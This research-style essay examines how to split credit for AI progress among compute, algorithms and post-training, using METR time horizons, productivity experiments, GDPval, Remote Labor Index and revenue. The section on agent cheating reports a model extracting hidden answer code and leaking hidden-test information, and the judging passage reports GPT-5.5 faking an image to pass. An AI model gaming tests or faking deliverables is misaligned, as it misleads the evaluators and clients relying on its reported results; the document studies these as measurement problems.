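Time horizons measure the length of task an agent can complete, whereas a preference vote judges a single answer. A task such as repairing a program takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Whitfill and colleagues estimated software progress from horizons, with post-training included, and the result was close to the estimate from pretraining loss, which leaves post-training out. One might have expected horizons to give post-training most of the credit, since no model gets far on these tasks without post-training and scaffolding. The horizon-based estimate depends heavily on how fast horizons are growing, and more recent growth rates give a very different answer.

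### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four files, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The method has three steps:

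1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead.
2. An agent, meaning a model with its scaffolding, attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

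P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. With a horizon of two hours and β = 0.86, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour horizon means two hours for a capable newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. This gap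 doesn't affect attribution as long as the ratio between newcomers' and maintainers' times is the same for short and long tasks, because it then multiplies every horizon equally.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240). Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects an attribution on a logarithmic scale.

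### Why small gains look large

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't undo a mistake. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ, which equals one half when

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 steps | 45 steps |
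| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When mistakes are rare, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent does this, though the gain would hardly be noticeable on a test of single steps.

Compute's share of the credit depends on how the gain is measured. If more compute raises an agent's success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent and post-training then raises it to 99.9 percent, compute accounts for 91 percent of the gain in accuracy but 9 percent of the gain in the number of steps the agent can complete. Compute and post-training each account for about half the gain when it is measured in doublings of that number.

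An agent can also lengthen its horizon by catching its own mistakes. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs half of its errors has the same 138-step horizon as one that makes half as many errors and repairs none. Real models seem to have improved in this way. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31 failures GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Post-training is a plausible cause, since reinforcement learning gives a model practice at recovering from mistakes, but the two models also differed in other ways. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

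The constant-error model is only a rough description. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) asks whether success decays exponentially with task length, and notes the wide gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. With a constant error rate, the 50 percent horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80 percent horizon. The measured ratio is four to six, so success falls off more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would imply.

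The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases. If attempts had succeeded or failed independently, with probabilities set only by the task's length, the figure would have been about 60 percent. So the horizon depends a lot on which tasks a model can do at all. A training stage that supplies a missing skill can therefore lengthen the horizon without making any other step more reliable.

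Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always be the same improvement, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. An input that improved while horizons were rising from 3 to 30 minutes would get too much credit, even on a logarithmic scale.

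This may affect METR's published horizons less than one would expect. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time, which smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, their estimates nearly matched METR's horizons. They suggest that METR may be measuring ability by accident, which would help with attribution.

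### Subtracting the effect of compute

Whitfill and colleagues treat software progress as a residual:

growth of software = (growth of horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so a fourfold rise counts as ln 4, or 1.39.

The researchers estimated the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute at about 0.454. With the same software, ten times the compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the compute. The researchers needed models that differed in little except compute, so they used two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's horizons from its scores on other benchmarks. They ran Llama on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does.

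Meta also trained all the Llama models on the same text whatever their size, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation within the families that a single slope explained from 91 to 95 percent, but the trend still flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If the elasticity does fall as compute grows, the formula understates software progress at the frontier, because dividing by a smaller elasticity leaves a larger residual.

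Combined with the long-run growth in horizons, this gives the estimate of 3.5-fold a year reported earlier, compared with 3-fold from pretraining loss. Taken at face value, these numbers are some evidence against the claim that post-training has a minor effect on loss but a dominant effect on usefulness. If post-training had greatly increased what models could do with their compute, the horizon estimate should be well above the loss estimate, but it is only slightly higher.

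But the 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, which is wide enough to include a very large effect from post-training. Suppose post-training brought a one-off gain between 2019 and 2025 equivalent to 1,000 times the compute. Spread over six years, that is a factor of 3.2 a year. Combined with 3-fold annual progress from everything else, it would give about 9.5-fold a year, which is well inside the interval. The two estimates also cover different years, since the loss data end in 2023. Their agreement is therefore only slight evidence against the claim.

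### A faster trend gives software more credit

Horizons have recently grown faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). Poleg, who charts METR's results on the site *Old/New*, fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. After METR updated its tasks in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

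The next table puts these rates into the formula, with the elasticity fixed at 0.454 and compute growing fourfold a year. The last two columns are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

| Trend | Doubling time | Software progress per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.7-fold | 51% |
| Whole series to April 2026 | 188 days | 4.8-fold | 47% |
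| Since 2023 | 129 days | 19-fold | 32% |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 41-fold | 27% |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 130-fold | 22% |

For the first row, the natural log of the horizon grows by ln 2 × 365/207 = 1.22 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.69, and subtracting 1.39 for compute leaves 1.31, or a factor of 3.7 a year.

The 89-day trend gives software more than three quarters of the credit and implies that a developer could match last year's best model with less than one percent of its training compute, which is hard to believe. The trend itself may be partly wrong, since it is based on few models and METR published it before correcting a statistical error in March 2026. Other possible explanations involve the two numbers that the table holds fixed.

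The elasticity may have risen. If software progress had stayed at 3.7-fold, an elasticity of about 1.06 would explain the 89-day doubling time. That is more than twice the measured value, but the measurement comes from two model families released in 2024, before developers trained reasoning models on a large scale. Reinforcement learning may well have made each extra unit of pretraining compute more productive, in which case some of the gain belongs to both inputs.

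Training compute may also have grown more than fourfold a year if reinforcement learning is counted. With eightfold growth, the 89-day trend implies software progress of about 65-fold a year. That is still very large, so uncounted compute can't be the main explanation.

The estimate of software progress also depends on the human task times. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are too low for the easiest problems, which would understate older models' horizons and overstate the growth rate. With an elasticity of 0.454, these doubling times give software progress of about 700-fold and 12-fold a year, respectively.

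The 700 figure is not credible because it combines a growth rate from one set of timings with an elasticity from another. If the estimated times stretch the scale, they raise both the growth rate and the elasticity, so the residual stays about the same. A similar mismatch may affect the lower rows of the table, where the growth rates come from new models and the elasticity from older ones.

### What counts as "without post-training"

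Post-training's contribution is hard to measure by comparing the horizons of a base model and the finished model, because a base model has almost no horizon. GPT-2 had only been pretrained, and its two-second horizon came from single-step questions that a model can answer by continuing text. On METR's tasks of a minute or more, the model usually has to run commands, read the results and decide when it has finished. A base model might write a sensible first command and then make up the computer's reply, because in its training text the reply comes next.

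Suppose a base model has a horizon of ten seconds and its post-trained version has one of two hours. The ratio is 720, which corresponds to two million times the compute at an elasticity of 0.454. That number is meaningless because there is no reason to think that a base model with two million times the compute would stop making up replies. It also doesn't show whether the post-training was any good, because basic instruction tuning with some examples of tool use might have captured much of the gain. Making a model usable as an agent in this way doesn't explain why this year's agents can complete longer tasks than last year's.

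A more useful baseline is the same base model with an older post-training recipe and the same scaffolding. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 may come close to this comparison. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5, released eight months later. If SemiAnalysis is right that both were built on GPT-4o, none of that rise came from more pretraining. At an elasticity of 0.454, a 4.5-fold increase in horizon is equivalent to using about 27 times the compute.

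This is probably the best evidence from task horizons for the claim about post-training, but it rests on an outside firm's unconfirmed account. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of better reinforcement learning methods, more reinforcement learning compute, and any change in how much the models reason before they act.

### Scaffolding and elicitation

The scaffold METR uses varies between models. Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks, a process known as elicitation, to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. The scaffold might be a simple loop called ReAct or a developer's own product such as Claude Code or Codex. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says METR ran most of the models in its dataset with one standard scaffold, slightly modified for o1 and its preview version.

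This makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it is a problem for attribution because gains from better scaffolding are counted in the software residual along with everything else. Even a scaffold that lengthened horizons by 20 percent would be worth 1.5 times the compute, and one that doubled them would be worth 4.6 times. If better scaffolds lengthened newer models' horizons by 20 percent each year, the 3.7-fold software progress on the long-run trend would be about 2.5-fold from the models and 1.5-fold from the scaffolding.

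There is little evidence on the size of the effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research on how different scaffolds change time horizons. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it also replaced the system that runs its evaluations, and it attributes only a small share of the resulting changes in horizons to the new system. This is mildly reassuring, although changing the evaluation system is different from improving the scaffold.

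Davidson and colleagues' older estimate gives the agent program LATS a compute-equivalent gain of more than ten, which would make a horizon at least 2.8 times as long at the same elasticity. The estimate may not apply to current models, because LATS made up for weaknesses that later training may have removed. For example, a scaffold that stopped an agent from repeating failed actions could have helped with 12 of the 31 GPT-4 failures that Kwa and colleagues examined, but with only 2 of the 32 o1 failures. If that pattern is general, credit has moved over time from scaffolding to post-training.

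Limits on time and text also affect the result. Each attempt has a maximum number of tokens, and METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough. A limit that is too low would reduce the scores of models that reason at length, and so understate the gains from their post-training.

### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

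| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

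The gap between the first and last rows is more than four and a half doublings, which is equivalent to about 2.6 years of progress at the 207-day rate, or a roughly 1,000-fold increase in compute. The scoring rule can therefore matter more than any of the inputs an analyst wants to compare.

The way exploits are scored may also change how much credit post-training gets. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, and if the reward comes from automatic tests, a model can learn to pass the tests without doing the work. Counting exploits as successes would then credit post-training with a skill that few users want. Counting them as failures could give it too little credit, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR notes that the wording of the prompt and of the task can change how often a model cheats, so the behaviour doesn't all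 come from training.

### Very long tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the model's time horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but by February 2026 METR described even this set as nearly saturated. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute is 0.454, the top of that interval corresponds to almost 300 times as much compute as the bottom. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

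The old scale may not hold when longer tasks are added. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of time beyond the present range. If difficulty barely rose over some range of longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement would look like several doublings of the task length an agent can complete.

METR extended the tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, citing The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also includes work that calls for judgment, on which the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue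 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results matter for attribution because a program could score every task in METR's original set. The large residuals since 2024 may therefore show what post-training does for work that a program can check, and overstate what it does for other work. The same may be true of the speedup in the ECI.

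There is some evidence against this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as changing conditions and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones. However, all of these tasks were scored automatically, and METR reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole of an agent's work.

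In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that horizons for real work are also growing more slowly. Between June and October, the length of research task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far less than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This record covers only five months at one company, but if horizons for such work doubled only once a year, the formula would put software progress at about 1.15-fold and give compute 91 percent of the credit. That calculation assumes an elasticity that comes entirely from tasks with checkable answers.

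## Economic value

A time horizon gives the length of a task but not what anyone would pay to have it done. Measures of economic value try to fill that gap, but the term covers at least four different quantities:

- the working time that a model saves the people who use it
- the quality of the work they finish with it
- the share of paid tasks that a model can do without help
- the revenue that a developer earns from it

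Different measures of economic value can easily give different results. A consultant may finish a report in half the time without writing a better one. A model that can't complete a single freelance project alone may still save freelancers hours every week. If an AI developer halves its prices, its revenue may fall even though its customers get the same help as before.

### An experiment on working time

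Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, divides the credit for time saved between compute and software. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included analysing a test of a new checkout page, choosing a steel supplier and correcting a junior analyst's report. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work that expert graders marked at 5 or more out of 7.

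Merali first pooled the 13 models to find the effect of having any AI. The average grade rose by 0.6 points, base earnings per minute rose by 81 percent, and earnings per minute including bonuses rose by 146 percent.

Even these basic results depend on the measure. The average task took 1,600 seconds without AI and 1,499 with it, a fall of 6 percent that could easily be due to chance. Earnings per minute rose much more because very fast workers dominate that average. If one worker finishes a $15 task in 5 minutes and another in 45, their earnings average $1.67 a minute. If both take 25 minutes, the average time is the same but they earn $0.60 a minute. The 81 percent rise also uses a statistically adjusted baseline of $0.69 a minute. Without the adjustment, the control group averaged $0.98 and the rise was 50 percent.

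Merali's forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade starts from the 81 percent. Using the 6 percent fall in average time instead would lower the forecast to about 7 percent. Both calculations assume that newer models cut task time by a further 8 percent a year for five years, to the midpoint of the decade. They then multiply the result by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's share of costs.

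### Splitting the yearly gain

The 8 percent a year comes from comparing newer models with older ones, and this is the gain that Merali divides between compute and software. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a line to the logarithm of task time against the model's release date. Time fell by 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year, which is about 8 percent.
2. Fit another line against the logarithm of training compute. Ten times the compute went with a fall of 0.0608, or about 6 percent. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase, so its part is 0.048 a year.
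3. Subtract the second figure from the first: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035. Merali credits this residual to algorithmic progress.

The method comes from growth accounting, in which economists credit technology with the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Merali's abstract credits 56 percent to compute and 44 percent to algorithms, but the subtraction gives 58 and 42 percent, as reported in the paper's discussion section.

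Dividing the residual by the effect of compute (0.035 ÷ 0.0608) gives a rate of software progress of 0.58 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.8-fold. This is close to the 3-fold rate from pretraining loss and the 3.5-fold rate from time horizons, but the agreement may well be luck, because the experiment's estimate of the effect of compute is very imprecise.

If compute had no effect, chance alone would produce a compute coefficient at least this far from zero about 31 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.31). The 95 percent interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from a 16 percent cut in task time to a 6 percent rise. Even if the yearly total were exactly 0.083, that interval would put compute's share between about −50 and 170 percent. Leaving out the adjustment for profession and task lowers the coefficient to 0.0463, which reduces compute's share to 44 percent and raises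 the estimate of software progress to about 10-fold a year.

The two lines also describe different groups of people. The release-date line includes the control group, with having no AI coded as a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The compute line covers only people who had AI. If every model saved people the same 10 percent of their time, the models would have made no progress, but the release-date line would still slope downwards because the people without AI are at its left end. Some of the 0.083 may therefore be the one-off benefit of having any model, which remains in the residual after the subtraction and is attributed to algorithmic progress.

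Another problem is that Merali's compute line probably gives compute too much credit. Merali writes that the line isolates the effect of scale, but randomly assigning workers to models doesn't separate the models' compute from their software. Whitfill's objection to the estimates based on pretraining loss therefore applies here too.

A modest link between compute and release date would distort the split. Suppose the true effect of ten times the compute were 0.03, about half the estimate, and models with ten times the compute were on average six months newer. Software would then contribute 0.059 a year. Six months of software progress would add 0.03 to the compute coefficient, bringing it to about 0.06, as in the experiment, while compute's true share would be only 28 percent. A regression that includes both compute and release date would help. Merali announces one, but the paper's tables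 show only regressions with one or the other. With 13 models, the combined estimate would probably be very imprecise anyway.

Even a correct residual wouldn't isolate the contribution of post-training, because it also includes the effects of better algorithms and better data. Merali also includes users' learning in the residual, although random assignment should have spread experienced users evenly across the models.

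The experiment also could show little of the benefit from the kinds of post-training that developers have recently emphasised. Participants used a plain chat window with little access to tools, so a model trained to operate a spreadsheet or run code could rarely do so for them. Merali acknowledges that this setup may understate what current models can do, particularly on tasks that need tools.

### Analytical and agentic tasks

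Merali classed a task as agentic if it required several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet or extracting figures from long documents. The other tasks were analytical, such as interpreting test results or writing a strategy memo. Access to AI raised total earnings per minute by $1.58 on analytical tasks and by $0.34 on agentic tasks, though the agentic gain could be due to chance.

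Merali doesn't divide the credit separately for the two kinds of task, but the published coefficients are enough to repeat the subtraction for each. The regressions in the last two rows of this table also adjust for participants' background, including their abilities and familiarity with AI.

| Tasks | Yearly fall in log time | Part due to compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.083 | 0.048 | 58% |
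| Analytical | 0.114 | 0.043 | 38% |
| Agentic | 0.049 | 0.053 | 108% |
| Analytical, adjusted | 0.110 | 0.008 | 7% |
| Agentic, adjusted | 0.101 | 0.057 | 57% |

Most of the differences are probably noise. None of the compute coefficients is distinguishable from zero, and adjusting for background moves compute's share by 31 points on analytical tasks and 51 on agentic ones. Taken literally, the third row means that algorithmic progress made agentic work slower. The chat window could also explain why algorithmic progress contributed little there, since it kept models from using the skills those tasks needed.

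### Better models without better work

The contrast in the experiment is much clearer when the measure is quality. For the analytical tasks, Merali had experts grade both the answers that models wrote alone and the work of people who used the models. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the grade of the models' own answers by 0.51 points but changed the grade of people's work by −0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.27. An analyst would therefore credit compute with a large gain in quality when grading the models' own answers, but with no gain when grading the work of people who used them.

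People without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks. With AI they averaged about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the drafts of the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but worsened the answers of the best models, which scored about 6 alone. Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is close to their own standard. Participants may also have stopped once the work looked good enough, although handing in the best models' answers unchanged would probably have earned them the bonus.

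For the quality of people's work, Merali's subtraction would give algorithms 106 percent of the credit, because grades rose by 0.38 points a year along the release-date line and compute contributed −0.02. But that line again includes the people without AI, so most of the 0.38 is probably the difference between having a model and not having one, rather than improvement in the models.

Better models do sometimes improve the work of the people who use them. In an earlier experiment on translation, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators worked either with one of 13 models or without AI. Ten times the compute raised their grades by 0.25 points out of 7 and cut their time by 12.3 percent. On the logarithmic scale used in the later study, the time saving is about 9 percent, compared with 6 percent in that study. The quality results may differ because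 translators could hand in a model's text with few changes, while consultants had to build an argument from it.

The gains also depended on who was using the model. Ten times the compute cut task time by 21.1 percent for translators who had been slower without AI, and by 4.9 percent for the faster ones. A study that recruited only fast translators would have given compute much less credit. The translation study doesn't separate compute from release date, so the effect it attributes to compute may include gains from better software.

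### Paid tasks without human help

Two benchmarks test whether a model can do a paid job alone. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and most of the tasks involve research and writing. Professionals devised the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Experts then choose between the model's work and a professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, at 74 percent. The experts preferred its work on 60 percent of tasks and called a tie on another 14 percent.

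*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as animating a product or drawing up a floor plan. On average, the projects cost $633 and took 29 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects (2.5 percent).

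By July 2026, the record was 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5 when evaluators had graded 218 of the 240 projects.

GPT-5.2 scored very differently on the two benchmarks. Its stronger versions scored 71 and 74 percent on GDPval, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists weaker settings of the model at 2.1 and 2.5 percent. More reasoning effort might have raised the RLI scores, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

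Project length probably isn't the explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on long RLI projects as on short ones, or slightly better, which is also why it doesn't calculate time horizons from RLI.

The kind of work better explains the difference between GDPval and RLI results. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, which language models handle well. RLI projects often require video, sound or 3D models, and a model has to open and inspect these to notice its own mistakes. Brand and Burnham add that the early RLI setup probably held models back, because it limited each attempt to an hour and its Linux desktop couldn't run some standard professional software.

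Such differences could also change the order of the models. One that writes well but can't check a drawing could lead on GDPval and trail on RLI. The order doesn't always change, as Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 on both RLI and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Among models that score near zero on RLI, a few projects can change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two projects.

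Ranking models by the dollar value of the projects they complete, instead of the number, can reverse their order within RLI. At launch, Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

### What an attribution would need

Neither benchmark can be used to divide credit among compute, algorithms and post-training. Doing so would require scores for models with known training compute, preferably including pairs that differ in only one of the three inputs. The published scores are for finished products that differ in all three, and often in scaffolding too.

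Changes in scaffolding make it hard to attribute RLI's rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent to better models. At launch, GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8 percent when it used a graphical desktop. For the newest models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the work. It also raised the spending limit per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Scale Labs gives the limit in the earlier tests as $30.

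The fairest comparison is between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which used the same scaffold. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its higher limit was meant to offset its higher prices, but it may still have had more room to revise its work. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup would show how much of the rise since February came from scaffolding.

RLI also doesn't count progress that falls short of an acceptable result, so the pass rate credits the whole gain to whichever improvement finally makes the work acceptable. This may make progress look more sudden than it is. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on AI performance in text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of abrupt jumps. Its tasks exclude the multimedia work that dominates RLI, so the two results aren't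 directly comparable.

Replacing the human evaluators would distort the trend further. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human pass rate of 3.3 percent on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the rates from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. Human evaluators can catch this by opening the 3D model. An analyst using the AI judge would have had a much larger gain to divide among the inputs, although some of that gain came from failed projects that looked better.

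### Revenue

Revenue has an advantage over any test, because customers are spending their own money on work they chose. Forecasters use it as an anchor for that reason. But it is also the hardest of the four quantities to attribute to training. In a simple case,

revenue = customers × use per customer × price

Suppose that in one year a developer's customers triple, each uses the model twice as much, and the price halves, so revenue triples. A better model may have contributed to all three changes, but so may other things. The developer may have made a deal to put the model in office software that millions of people already use. Companies may have become willing to trust it with confidential documents, or their employees may have learned what to ask it. If an analyst subtracts an estimate for compute and calls the rest algorithmic progress, algorithms will be credited with any revenue growth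 that came from these other causes.

Better software can also lower revenue even as it benefits customers more. If the software makes a model cheaper to run and competition forces the developer to pass on the saving, customers pay less for the same help. Revenue then falls unless they use the model enough to make up for the lower price.

The translation experiment shows that revenue may reflect little of the time people save. The average task took 187 seconds less with AI, which adds up to about 72 hours of translators' time over nearly 1,400 tasks. Merali reports that running the models for all these tasks cost less than a dollar, so an analyst who valued the models by what they cost to use would put the benefit at under a dollar.

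Prices also affect autoflation, one of RLI's own measures. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the fall in the cost of all 240 projects if clients always choose the cheapest acceptable work. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on an acceptable version of a $200 project, the client would save $50. Halving the price of the same model would raise the saving to $125.

Revenue can lag behind model improvements because it also depends on how customers use the models. In Merali's consulting experiment, people produced work of much the same quality with weak and strong models. A customer who saw the same result would have little reason to pay extra for the strong model, except to save time. Revenue from an existing model can also keep growing long after training ends as more companies find uses for it, and that growth doesn't come from new compute, algorithms or post-training.

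The work customers want done also changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. A developer whose model suits those projects could earn more without improving the model.

A developer could measure how a newer model itself affects customer spending by randomly assigning customers to either that model or an older one, at the same price and in the same product, and comparing the two groups. This would remove most of the influence of price and distribution, but it wouldn't show how much of the remaining difference came from compute, algorithms or post-training.

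## Which measure suits forecasting and which suits regulation

Revenue is close to what economic forecasters want to predict, but it can't be measured until a model is on sale, which is too late for a regulator who wants to act on a dangerous model before then.

A forecaster needs a measure with a steady trend, a close link to the outcome being forecast, and inputs with predictable growth. Pretraining loss has a smooth trend and depends on inputs that developers plan in advance, but an economist can infer almost nothing about jobs from next year's loss. Revenue is directly linked to the economy, but it depends on prices, contracts and habits that nobody can project from a training plan. Time horizons are a compromise because they describe work that people do and rise with compute and software, but their doubling time ranges from 89 to 207 days depending on the period.

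A rule needs a measure that officials can observe before any harm occurs, that is easy to verify and hard for developers to manipulate, and that rises with the danger. Officials can learn about training compute early and check it easily, but it is only loosely related to danger. Tests of dangerous capabilities track danger much more closely, but they take more work and can't be run until there is a model to test. Loss would be a poor basis for a rule because a developer could lower it by choosing easier text.

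### Forecasting a compute slowdown

A forecaster who expects every input to keep growing at its old rate can extend the trend. If one input is likely to slow down, the forecaster needs to estimate how much that input contributed to the trend.

Whitfill and colleagues made such a forecast for time horizons. They started from OpenAI's projection of its computing budget to 2030, which the news site The Information reported. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the 2029 to 2030 growth rate continues after 2030, and that computing gets cheaper as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025.

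Their theory of software progress, in which compute for experiments is the limiting input, comes from the economics of research, where new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, it gives

growth of software = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ is how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

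growth of horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Only the last term changes over time, so slower compute growth slows horizon growth in proportion. The forecast fails if AI systems keep improving their own software ever faster without more compute (a software-only singularity).

The next table shows how much the time for the horizon to grow tenfold depends on this theory. It uses the elasticity of 0.454 and software progress of 3.5-fold a year. These are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper.

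| Growth of compute | Software progress unaffected | Software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Twofold a year | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| None | 4.0 years | Never |

Both columns attribute 52 percent of the growth to compute. They differ on whether software would have improved without growing compute, which can't be determined from an attribution of past gains. Compute's share matters only if software progress is independent of compute growth. In that case, halving compute growth slows the growth of horizons by 26 percent, or by 11 percent if compute's share is only 22 percent, as the 89-day trend implies.

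In the published forecast, a one-week horizon at 50 percent success arrives about two years later than on the old trend, and a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because models still have more progress to make when compute growth slows.

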